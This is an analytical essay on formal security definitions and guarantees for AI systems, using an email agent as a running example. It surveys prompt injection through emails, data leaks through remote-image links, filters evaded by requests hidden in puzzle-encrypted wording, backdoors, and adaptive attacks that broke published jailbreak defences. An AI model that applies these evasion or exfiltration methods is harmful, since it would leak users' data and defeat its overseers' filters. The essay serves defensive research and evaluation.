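The company could therefore promise that an attacker who sends at most 300 emails, and has no other access, obtains private data with probability below 1%. Testers can refute this claim but cannot prove it, because they measure only attacks that someone has tried, and a better attack can reduce the number of emails needed. A cryptographic reduction also covers attacks that nobody has thought of, but it requires a hard problem to reduce to, and a language model's good behaviour does not rest on one.

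### The AIOracle game

Villa and colleagues describe chatbots, classifiers and agents alike with two algorithms, LEARN and INFER, and call any such system an AIOracle. LEARN runs in rounds, such as pre-training and fine-tuning, and each round uses a corpus that the algorithm GENERATE_DATA draws from the world's information. INFER takes a prompt and a context, which holds the developer's instructions, stored data and the output of tools. The predicate φ applies to the prompt, context and result together, and can combine separate tests for helpfulness and harmlessness.

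The framework has two games. The completeness game has no attacker. The developers train the system on honest data, and some efficient algorithm picks a prompt and a context without seeing the model. The system is p-complete if the result passes φ with probability at least p for every such algorithm.

In the security game an adversary picks the prompt and tries to make the result fail φ. Four flags set its other powers:

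- **see_model**: it can inspect the model after a round of training.
- **inject_learn**: it can replace the training data in a round.
- **inject_infer**: it can choose the context.
- **black_box**: it can query the finished model before attacking.

A second predicate, ψ, excludes trivial wins, much as the session-key definition does. For example, an adversary who controls all the training data could win trivially by teaching the model that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can. The framework does not cover an attacker with partial knowledge of the model's internals.

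The adversary's advantage is its probability of winning minus 1 − p, the failure rate that completeness already permits. A small advantage is reassuring only when p is close to 1, because the algorithm in the completeness game also chooses the context and could choose an email with hidden instructions. If a stock injection that requires no knowledge of the model works 30% of the time, the agent is at most 0.7-complete, and the attacker's advantage is zero.

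The definitions also refer to polynomial-time adversaries. For a particular model, an author would need to replace that phrase with a budget of queries and computing time.

### Adding a filter

If φ combines two tests, developers can assign each to a separate system. In Villa and colleagues' dual construction, a "creative" AIOracle proposes a result and a "boring" one accepts or rejects it. If the boring one rejects it, the user gets an empty answer. For the email agent, the creative system would be responsible for writing a useful summary and the boring one for stopping leaks.

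Their theorem bounds the system's failure probability by the sum of its parts' failure probabilities. If the creative part is p₁-complete and the boring part is p₂-complete, the system is at least (p₁ + p₂ − 1)-complete, so if each part is right 95% of the time, the system is right at least 90% of the time. The bound also holds under attack. If an adversary can make one part fail with probability 5% and the other with probability 3%, it can make the system fail with probability at most 8%.

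The proof sketch wrongly assumes that the combined system fails only when one of its parts fails. Suppose the creative system always writes useful summaries that leak, and the boring system always correctly rejects them. Both parts do their jobs perfectly, so the bound gives a success rate of 100%, but the user never receives a summary. The theorem therefore holds only if an empty answer satisfies φ, which means giving up on helpfulness whenever the boring system rejects a summary.

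*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a similar problem in practice. In one experiment with agents that carried out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. There are also proven limits on how complete a filter can be.

### Privacy and learning

Villa and colleagues also prove that a common definition of privacy for training data conflicts with completeness. In the privacy game, the adversary chooses all but one item of the training set and names two candidates for the remaining item. A coin toss decides which candidate is used to train the model. The adversary then inspects the model and guesses which candidate was used, and is right with probability ½ + ε. Privacy requires ε to be small for every adversary.

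Now take a classifier that learns from n labelled pictures to tell cats from dogs and is right about a new picture with probability p. Flip the label on one training picture. The probability that the classifier gives its original answer can change by at most 2ε, because otherwise the adversary could use that answer to tell which label the model had seen. After all n flips, the total change is at most 2nε. But the classifier knows the words "cat" and "dog" only from its examples, so it now calls cats dogs as reliably as it used to call them cats. It gives the originally correct answer with probability 1 − p. Therefore p − (1 − p) ≤ 2nε, which simplifies to

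p ≤ ½ + nε.

In cryptography ε is usually negligible, and then the classifier is hardly better than a coin toss. With 10,000 pictures and ε = 2^−40, it can be right at most 50.000001% of the time. The conflict depends heavily on ε, although Villa and colleagues call it fundamental. At ε = 0.00005, where the adversary guesses right 50.005% of the time, the bound is already 100%, so it rules out nothing. The asymptotic version of the theorem does not show this threshold, which is another reason to state results concretely.

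They advise protecting only the data that need it. Developers can treat confidential data differently during training, remove them beforehand, or have φ reject any result that reveals them. Each option requires a way to recognise confidential data, which is a separate classification problem.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple, Nora Ammann, Steve Omohundro and others proposed in 2024, developers write the safety test in mathematics instead of taking it as given. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check each output against the specification before the output can take effect. In Omohundro's version, the AI has to supply a proof with its output,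 and a simple gatekeeper checks the proof.

Ammann wants the world model to be a "sound overapproximation", which means that every statement in it is true, but it leaves many things unspecified. For example, it may specify only that a temperature will stay below 50, not the exact value. If the system is safe at every temperature below 50, it is safe at the real one.

No proof inside the model can show that the model is sound. If the room contains a second heater that the modeller did not know about, the temperature may reach 60 even though the proof is valid. An attacker can look for such omissions. Omohundro accepts that security needs a model of the adversary too. Proofs about the software are enough if attackers can use only the digital channels that the designers provided, but if attackers can tamper with the machine, the designers also need a model of the physical device.

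Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, doubts that anyone can build adequate world models. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says one suggested application would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Commenting on Ammann's reply, he called the proposal "vaporware" and said monitoring a running system for anomalies, which she also recommends, would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Another commenter asked how anyone would write a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a guarantee against manipulation would seem to need.

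Hatfield-Dodds is right that nobody had demonstrated the approach on a hard case, although the proposal was less than a year old. His point about monitoring is weaker, because a guarantee depends on its assumptions and monitoring can reveal when one fails. Omohundro answered the biological objection by proposing a narrower safety property. A biosafety board would list the DNA sequences that a synthesis machine may produce, and the gatekeeper would only have to stop an AI from making anything else. The proof would involve no biology, because the board would already have made the biological judgement.

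The difficulty remains when the world model is learned from data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works on learned world models and concludes that accurate prediction is not enough to make them safe, because errors in observation, memory or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions.

The best-known attempt to put the idea into practice, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, has changed direction. ARIA, a British government research funder, set it up in 2024, partly to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI. General-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally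 verified firewall, which has the kind of clear boundary that Dodds looks for.

Ammann has since become director. In her programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), she reports that £18 million has gone to tools for modelling and proof instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. As AI systems produce more of the proofs, she expects the trusted base to shrink towards the specifications and their assumptions. The programme therefore funds tools that help people audit both by showing them edge cases and counterexamples.

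### The email agent under both approaches

Villa and colleagues give the example of an email agent whose user asks for a summary of unread mail. The first call to the model returns a short program that fetches the messages, passes them to the model in a second call, and shows the user the resulting summary. The outputs of both calls have to pass φ, so the second call must not obey instructions hidden in an email.

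Whoever writes the specification first has to decide whether the strangers' text counts as prompt or context. This program makes it part of the second prompt, but the framework's definitions class tool output as context. The adversary always controls the prompt but needs the inject_infer flag to control the context, so an attack by malicious email requires the flag only if the email counts as context.

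φ also needs a definition of a leak. If the user asks the agent to send her new address to Anna, private data should leave the mailbox. If a message that seems to come from Anna asks for the address, whether sending it is a leak depends on whether the user would have agreed. The game also evaluates only a single call. An agent might copy a password into a draft in one step and send the draft in the next, and φ could fail to detect the leak unless the context records the earlier step. Villa and colleagues make a similar criticism of Conseca, a system that checks an agent's actions one at a time.

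Under Guaranteed Safe AI, the author would write a world model that lists the messages, the addresses and the effect of each action. No formula can reliably detect whether a reply paraphrases a payslip, but the author can overapproximate by treating everything the agent sends after reading a private message as containing that message. The specification forbids sending such mail to any address the user has not approved. A verifier can check this rule without interpreting the emails. The rule will also block a harmless reply to a stranger if the agent has already read the payslip.

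Suppose the summary includes a link to a remote image, which the user's mail program fetches automatically. The image's web address can carry private text to whoever runs the server. If, in the world model, a summary reaches only the user, the proof is still valid even though the data have leaked. In the AIOracle game this result fails φ, assuming φ means what the company wants, but nobody can run φ to detect the failure.

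| | AIOracle game | Guaranteed Safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's powers | Explicit, as flags | Explicit only if the author models the adversary |
| Effects of each action | Left to φ | Explicit in the world model, which may omit some |
| What counts as a leak | Left to φ | Explicit, as a rule that may be too strict or too loose |
| Form of the guarantee | A probability of failure in one call | A proof or bound that covers everything the world model allows |

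*Containment Verification* (2026) shows what even a working proof about agents has to exclude. Its guarantee covers only effects that pass through a verified boundary, so it excludes direct network access, bugs in the underlying software and hardware faults. It also excludes truthfulness and manipulation, because judging them requires interpreting what the AI wrote. The main theorem applies to a mathematical model of the system and does not extend to the Python code that actually runs. Other agent designers aim for a similarly narrow property, control-flow integrity, under which untrusted data cannot add actions to the agent's plan.

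AI can translate a rule from plain English into formal language, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that these translations often have the wrong meaning, even though their syntax is usually correct. If the meaning is wrong, a verifier would prove that the agent obeys a rule nobody intended. Before relying on the proof, the company would need someone to read the formal rule and work out which emails it allows.

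## Limits on what can be specified or guaranteed for AI systems

If attackers keep breaking the email agent, its designers need to know whether any system could meet the specification before they revise it again. Sometimes no program can check a required property, the check would take too long, or nobody can define the property. Two properties can also conflict. For example, privacy for training data conflicts with completeness when ε is tiny.

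### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and classifiers that developers put around a model, and prompts that get past them are called jailbreaks. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* by the NIST scientist Vassilev (2026), adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that if a program can list a consistent set of rules strong enough for basic arithmetic, those rules cannot prove every truth of arithmetic.

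Vassilev starts with an ideal system that takes prompts of any length. Γ is the set of prompts that its owner's policy blocks. Γ is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. A checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. The theorem is that every checker has some true statement that it will never accept, whatever proof anyone offers.

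He uses the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt in Γ. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many x. A program could search all the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs until the checker accepts this statement for some x, and then output that x. The program would consist of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. If it ever found an x, it would be a program shorter than n bits that outputs x, and the statement would be false. It therefore never finds one, which means the checker accepts none of these true statements.

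Vassilev's proof does not support his conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs x, not whether x is harmful. By his definition of Γ, the policy already blocks every x in the proof. The search program also needs a way to recognise forbidden prompts, and a guardrail could use the same test.

The step from Gödel to jailbreaks is therefore an analogy, and it also breaks down because a guardrail that cannot tell whether a prompt is harmful can block it anyway, whereas a mathematician who cannot prove a statement has no such fallback. A guardrail that blocks everything is finite, and no prompt gets past it. Any impossibility theorem about guardrails must therefore require that they let useful prompts through, and Vassilev's doesn't. Applying Gödel's theorem to the model itself would need further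 argument because, as *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) points out, a language model may contradict itself from one prompt to the next and may not be able to express enough arithmetic.

Vassilev has a second version for real models, which limit prompt length. But that limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a list of all the forbidden ones would be a perfect guardrail. He notes that nobody has the resources to check every possible prompt, which is a serious practical obstacle but not incompleteness.

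He may still be right about the guardrails now in use. He cites a public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time, and he lists many ways to disguise a request in ordinary language. This evidence supports his practical advice better than the theorem does.

### Policies that no program can check

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a limit that takes usefulness into account. It considers a model that can output any finite text, and a guard, which is a program that blocks or passes each output. A policy is decidable if some program can always work out whether a text violates it. Decidable policies are the only ones for which a guard can avoid both kinds of error, passing something forbidden and blocking something permitted. Under any other policy, a guard that lets nothing forbidden through must also block infinitely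 many permitted outputs.

An algorithm can check whether a text contains banned phrases, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether running it would do something harmful. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. A guard that classified every program correctly could be used to settle any conjecture that a search might refute, but Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out such a guard.

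In practice the errors may be rare. Amer and colleagues show that for any given pattern of use, some guard blocks everything forbidden while keeping the rate of wrongly blocked outputs as low as desired, although no general method finds that guard. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one he could identify, but someone who knows about the test can write a program that does nothing unsafe until step 129. Limiting how long programs can run makes the rule decidable, but a checker that is always right then needs about as much time as the limit allows.

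Designers can avoid the prediction problem by stopping a harmful action when the program attempts it. A monitor that can check and stop every action can enforce a ban on listed actions without error.

### Filters weaker than the model

A policy can be decidable and still take too long to check. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) asked whether developers can make an untrusted model safe by adding a filter that is much faster than the model and cannot see its internals. The filter is allowed to query the model during training. In use, it must let through most innocent prompts, which must be highly varied.

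Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working at once. In the standard puzzle, the solver must find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, the product of two secret primes. To do this, the solver has to square r, then square the result, and so on t times. With n = 33, r = 2 and t = 5, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can instead replace the exponent 2⁵ = 32 with 12, its remainder on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and 2¹² also leaves a remainder of 4. When t is huge, this shortcut saves almost all the work.

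In the proof, an attacker encrypts a forbidden request so that only the solution to a puzzle can decrypt it. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits. Text-generating programs use random bits to choose words, so the attacker can use these bits to generate a prompt that looks ordinary. A specially built model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can tell this prompt from an innocent one barely better than by guessing, so it must block innocent prompts about as often as it blocks these.

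The theorem shows that there are models that no much faster filter can protect. It doesn't show this for every model, and Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. "Much faster" is also a strong condition, since if the puzzle takes t steps, the filter gets fewer than about t^ε steps, for some fixed ε below 1.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* reports that any safety system with fewer resources than its model will always have vulnerabilities, which goes further than the theorem. But the article also describes an experiment in which Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues got past the filters of several commercial chatbots by disguising requests so that the models could decode them but the filters could not. The gap in computing power therefore matters for ordinary models too.

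More powerful filters can also fail, though under more unusual conditions. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a filter that runs longer than the model cannot detect the hidden requests. Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem about output filters. They construct a model and a measure of harm for which deciding whether an output is harmful requires solving a puzzle that no efficient filter can solve. Villa and colleagues restate this theorem in their framework, with the filter as the "boring" AIOracle, so for some choices of φ no efficient boring system can do its job.

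Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, and their theorems don't rule out defences that have it. According to *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), a probe that reads the internals avoids the problem of finding hidden triggers from outside, but is limited by its own accuracy. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), however, argues that filters with limited computation may miss some harmful outputs even with full access.

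For the email agent, the designers could sort possible requirements like this:

| Requirement | Can the agent meet it without exception? |
|---|---|
| Send no text containing a listed phrase | Yes, because a program can check each message |
| Send mail only to approved addresses | Yes, if a monitor sees every attempt and can stop it |
| Attach no program that would delete files when run | Only by also refusing some safe programs, or by limiting how long programs can run |
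| Obey no harmful instruction hidden in an email | For some models, not with a much faster filter alone |
| Send nothing harmful | Nobody can say until someone defines harm |

### Harm without a definition

Alignment with human values is the hardest requirement to fit into cryptography's pattern. Goldwasser told Quanta Magazine that she does not know what such alignment means, "since human values seem to be a moving target".

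*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the difficulty by comparing language models with image classifiers, which label pictures. In a typical attack on a classifier, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and succeeds if the label is wrong. Both the size of the change and the success of the attack are easy to measure. An attack on a language model succeeds if the answer is harmful, and researchers usually ask another language model to judge that. Many of these judges count any answer except a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. A defence that uses the same judge as its filter automatically gets a perfect score.

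The attacker's powers are also hard to define. It makes sense to limit how much an attacker can alter an image, because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. A language model should not give a harmful answer whatever text it receives, so researchers let the attacker write anything. They then have to decide whether to count trivial attacks, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage.

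Some researchers reply that language models should be the easier case, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that a user can split a harmful request into innocent questions. They recommend studying narrow problems with formal definitions, though they warn that even the image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. Qi et al. (2025) similarly advise researchers to limit their claims to constrained, well-defined threat models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Cryptography also advanced this way, when Goldwasser and Micali defined what a ciphertext may reveal and did not address other aspects of privacy. The objection is therefore strong against a specification that forbids harm in general, but much weaker against a narrow one, such as a rule that forbids sending mail to unapproved addresses.

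Without an agreed definition, researchers can also publish jailbreaks unrelated to any real harm. *How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a 2025 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that much of the literature never checks whether its jailbreaks are relevant to real safety issues. Many benchmarks count answers as failures even when developers' current policies allow them, while researchers have mostly ignored attacks spread over a long conversation, which are common in practice. Rando makes a related complaint in *do not write jailbreak papers*, published in ICLR Blogposts, comparing the field to a competition for slightly higher success rates. He wants new attacks to target systems claimed to be robust and to use requests that violate the developer's actual policy. Some colleagues replied that incremental papers train people who may later make breakthroughs. He largely agreed,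 but would still prefer that those people work on more promising problems.

### Security without a hard problem

Encryption relies on problems that people have tried for decades to solve, but the usual defences for language models have no such foundation. Developers train the model on known attacks, add classifiers or randomly alter the input. Rando and colleagues say none of these methods allows a precise analysis of security.

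In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini explains why trained models are easy to attack. Developers train a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers to reduce its errors. An attacker can use the same method to adjust the input so that the errors increase. Nobody can search an ordinary compiled program for bugs this way. The method works less well on text, which cannot be changed in small steps as pixels can, and in 2025 Rando and colleagues reported that human attackers still did better than automated ones against language models. This difficulty makes attacks more laborious, but it is not a hard mathematical problem on which anyone could base a security proof.

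Hard problems help the attacker in Ball and colleagues' theorems, but Vaikuntanathan gives an example in which one helps the defender. Some image-matching systems turn each picture into a list of numbers and then compress the list. An attacker may try to frame someone by finding two very different pictures that match after compression. Vaikuntanathan and three colleagues showed that compressing the list by multiplying it by a random matrix limits this attack if the list contains only whole numbers in a small range and a new problem is hard. They had to conjecture that the problem is hard because the usual assumptions of cryptography were not enough, and Vaikuntanathan invites others to disprove the conjecture. The guarantee also applies only to the compression step, so it doesn't cover an attacker who fools the trained network that produces the list.

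Some guarantees don't depend on a computationally hard problem. Suppose a model is meant to compute a linear function f but contains a backdoor that nobody can detect. A user who wants f(x) can choose a random r, ask the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract the second answer from the first. If x contains the trigger, adding r hides it, so the backdoor almost certainly stays inactive. Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues developed this idea for tasks that are close to linear functions or polynomials. Language is far less regular, though Vaikuntanathan points to early evidence of a simple structure in language models' predictions. The monitor that checks the email agent's addresses doesn't depend on a hard problem either, because it is ordinary software that people can verify.

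### Models that change

Developers often update commercial language models without announcing it, and may add or change filters at the same time, whereas a standard cipher stays the same from year to year. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers then cannot confirm whether a result still holds. Following Vassilev's advice to keep updating guardrails makes this problem worse, because each update makes earlier measurements less informative.

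The security game and threat model in a specification can stay the same across many versions of a model, just as the 1991 definition of chosen-ciphertext security has outlasted many encryption schemes. The measured probability of failure applies only to the version tested. A rule about addresses can hold for any model if separate code enforces it, but testers have to remeasure properties of the model's own words, such as whether its summaries are honest, after every update.

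### Failures before the definition is corrected

Cryptographers took more than seven years to revise their definitions after each of two attacks, Davida's and Kocher's. An AI system could cause serious damage in that time.

Definitions sometimes come before attacks, as with Bleichenbacher's attack, but they protect people only if engineers use them. Ball and colleagues warn against dismissing attacks that look artificial. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed a theoretical curiosity until someone used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million.

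Designers can also limit the damage while the definition is still wrong. Amer and colleagues give α × σ × λ as a lower bound on the expected loss per use of a system, where α is the probability that the user is an attacker, σ is the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the minimum loss from such an output. If one use in 10,000 is an attack, 1% of attacks succeed and each success costs at least $10 million, the expected loss is at least $10 per use. A better filter reduces σ, but only for attacks that it recognises. Removing an agent's access to a bank account reduces λ even for attacks that nobody has thought of. NIST reports that Vassilev likewise recommends limiting the impact of attacks and recovering quickly, while constantly searching for new attack prompts to make attacks too expensive to be worth attempting.

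Recovery does not help if the harm is irreversible, so designers can then allow only what they can show to be safe, which makes the system less useful. Pérez-Acle tried a very simple rule of this kind on every possible program in a small mathematical model. It admitted 72% of the safe programs with three states but only 47% of those with five. A more sophisticated rule could do better. Amer and colleagues also warn that refusing more is not always safer, because the blocked outputs may include a warning or a remedy. For example, an email agent that withholds every suspicious message might withhold a bank's fraud alert.

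## Testing a specification before relying on it

Suppose the company has narrowed its promises about the email agent to ones that some system could meet. It now promises that the agent will send mail only to approved addresses and that an attacker with a stated budget will almost never obtain private data. The company could still be wrong about whether its agent meets this specification, or about what the specification means. Testers can attack the agent, search the specification for conflicting rules, and, if someone has proved a theorem about the agent, check what the theorem covers.

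### Attacks designed for the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of AI defences repeat a mistake from research on image classifiers. Researchers published image-classifier defences at leading conferences, and others regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks, as Anish Athalye and colleagues did in 2018 and Florian Tramèr and colleagues did in 2020. Athalye's group concluded that an evaluation is convincing only if it includes strong adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

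Researchers who defended language models mostly ignored this advice. Many tested their defences on fixed collections of prompts that had worked against earlier models. A defence can block all of these prompts and still fail against an attacker who has studied it. Others ran a general-purpose attack program on a small budget, without adjusting it to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some of these aim to stop jailbreaks and others aim to stop prompt injection. They cover four common techniques, ranging from extra instructions in the prompt to training the model on examples of attacks. The team used four classes of attack. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internals to estimate which changes to a prompt will help. In reinforcement learning attacks, a second language model suggests prompts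 and learns from their scores. Search-based attacks repeatedly vary the prompts that have done best so far. The fourth was human red-teaming, in an online competition with over 500 participants. For each defence, the team chose the attack it thought most likely to work, and it checked the successes by hand to make sure they didn't merely exploit the scoring.

Most of the 12 defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, both to keep an agent focused on what its user wants. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but the search-based attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human competitors found 265 successful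 attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. A third defence, RPO, adds a prompt that its designers optimised against known jailbreaks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time and the gradient-based attack 96%. The same kinds of attack worked with or without these three defences.

These figures refute the original claims, but they can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested them on different benchmarks. They also don't measure the resources an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence works at all. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary AI chips is far less secure than a cryptographic problem. Assuming a powerful attacker is fair when testing a defence that is claimed to be robust, but a company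 that promises safety only against attackers with limited resources also needs to know how much an attack requires. Because a search makes many attempts at each task, a 95% success rate doesn't mean that a single email has a 95% chance of working.

The attacker's budget may leave out practice on another copy of the model. The email agent's specification allows the attacker 300 emails, whereas one well-known gradient-based attack makes 256,000 queries (512 at each of 500 steps) to optimise a passage of only 20 tokens. But if the attacker can rent the same model and practise on it, only the finished emails count towards the 300. The specification rules this out with the phrase "no other access", so testers who follow it will never find the problem. They could instead give some attackers a copy of the agent to practise on and see how much better those attackers do.

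Both attackers and defenders have had much stronger models since 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. Fixed tests still deserve distrust, because an attacker can always study a defence after its designer has finished it.

### Knowing what counts as a break

Testers can find flaws faster if they know exactly what would count as one. Rogaway's evidence is that he broke dual counter mode, the National Security Agency's scheme, in less than a day. This is one story from a leading advocate of definitions who was also an expert on this kind of encryption, so his skill may account for some of the speed. But a second group also broke the scheme quickly, which makes it less likely that he was just lucky.

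Clear rules also help automated attackers. StruQ, another of the 12 defences, comes with a test in which the attacker wins if the model prints a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. A program can check for the phrase, so an attack that learns from scores gets a reliable score for every attempt. No program can check as reliably whether an answer is harmful. But the phrase itself is harmless, so the company may learn little about the harm it wants to prevent by testing with such an easily checked goal.

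A published definition also helps hostile attackers. Cryptographers accept this and, following a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, assume that the adversary knows how the system works. Nasr and colleagues make the same assumption about AI defences. A company that hides its specification may delay some attackers, but it also loses the help of people like Rogaway.

### Searching a model specification for conflicts

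Model specifications don't define a game, so nobody can break one in this sense. Testers can still look for situations where a specification's requirements conflict or leave the answer open. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*.

The researchers began with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in ordinary use, such as diplomatic cooperation and national sovereignty. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values in each pair. They also produced versions in which the user already leans strongly to one side. This gave them over 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a varied set of 300,000. In one scenario, a user who meets the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats,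 that moving to cloud computing will definitely cut IT costs by 50%. In another, the user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-old shoplifters, with no moral.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer for each value, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly favoured). Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger of the two as their measure of disagreement. Suppose three of OpenAI's five models write the confident paragraph and score 5 for doing what the user asked, while the other two add caveats and score 1. The standard deviation is about 2, above the threshold of 1.5 for high disagreement. Scores of 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3 would give only 0.75.

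At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000. To test whether disagreement points to faults in a specification, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's, then the only detailed public one. Three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read it and graded the answers of OpenAI's five models by majority vote. An answer failed if the graders found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row of the table is based on 1,000 scenarios.

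| Scenarios | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

All five models failed together 4.6 times as often in the last group as in random scenarios. In a separate comparison, all five failed in 9.7% of high-disagreement scenarios and 0.7% of low-disagreement ones, a more than 13-fold difference. Zhang and colleagues summarise these results as a violation rate 5 to 13 times higher, but that range covers only cases in which all five models fail. Even in the high-disagreement scenarios, at least one model passed more than 90% of the time.

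The cases in which all five varied answers fail are still the most informative, because the document may forbid every possible answer. In such cases, Zhang and colleagues found principles that directly contradicted each other and principles that readers could interpret in different ways. For example, if a document required a model always to write what the user asks and never to mislead anyone, no answer to the cloud computing request would comply unless the document also ranked the two rules. They also found cases where very different answers all passed and the document gave no guidance on which was better. That is a fault only if its writers didn't mean to leave the choice open.

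### A fault in the document or in the training

Zhang and colleagues reason that an unclear rule produces inconsistent training signals, so models learn to behave differently. This is plausible for OpenAI's five models, which share a specification, but less plausible for all 12 models, because their developers may want different behaviour. For example, Claude models consistently favoured ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favoured efficiency.

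Even OpenAI's five models, which include GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, could disagree about a clear rule if some learned it better than others. All five could also break a clear rule if they shared a bad habit, such as giving in to users who insist. If someone can write an answer that satisfies every principle in a particular case, the specification doesn't contradict itself there, and the fault lies in the training.

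Disagreement among the graders is better evidence about the text, because they had the rules in front of them and judged the same answers. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These figures imply that graders who gave the same mix of verdicts at random would have agreed about 48% of the time. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the principles and their wording.

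The graders' disagreement has a large effect on the results. If an answer fails whenever a single grader objects, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. In about 40% of these scenarios, the verdict depends on how many graders have to object. A formal specification is meant to let anyone recognise a violation, and one with this problem would not. Specification writers can use such cases to find which terms need clearer definitions or more examples.

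### What the Signal proofs cover

With a formal specification, a program can check whether a proof is valid, so graders don't have to vote on it. But people still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they need. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs about Signal, a messaging app whose protocol also protects messages on WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents produced the proofs.

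An agent guided by people wrote the specification in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check. The researchers also needed a formal description of AArch64, the instruction set of most phone processors, to reason about the compiled program that a device runs. Other agents then searched for proofs. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that everyone has to trust.

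The theorems cover forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again some time after a theft. They also cover authentication and the secrecy of the handshake, in which two users set up their first shared key.

Some of the proofs are computational, meaning they use games and probabilities like those for the pseudorandom generator. Others are symbolic, meaning they assume that encryption can't be broken without the key and test whether an attacker could still learn a secret by combining the available messages and operations. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers, under stated assumptions about the underlying cryptography. A symbolic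 proof covers the handshake against a future quantum computer.

### Putting old bugs back

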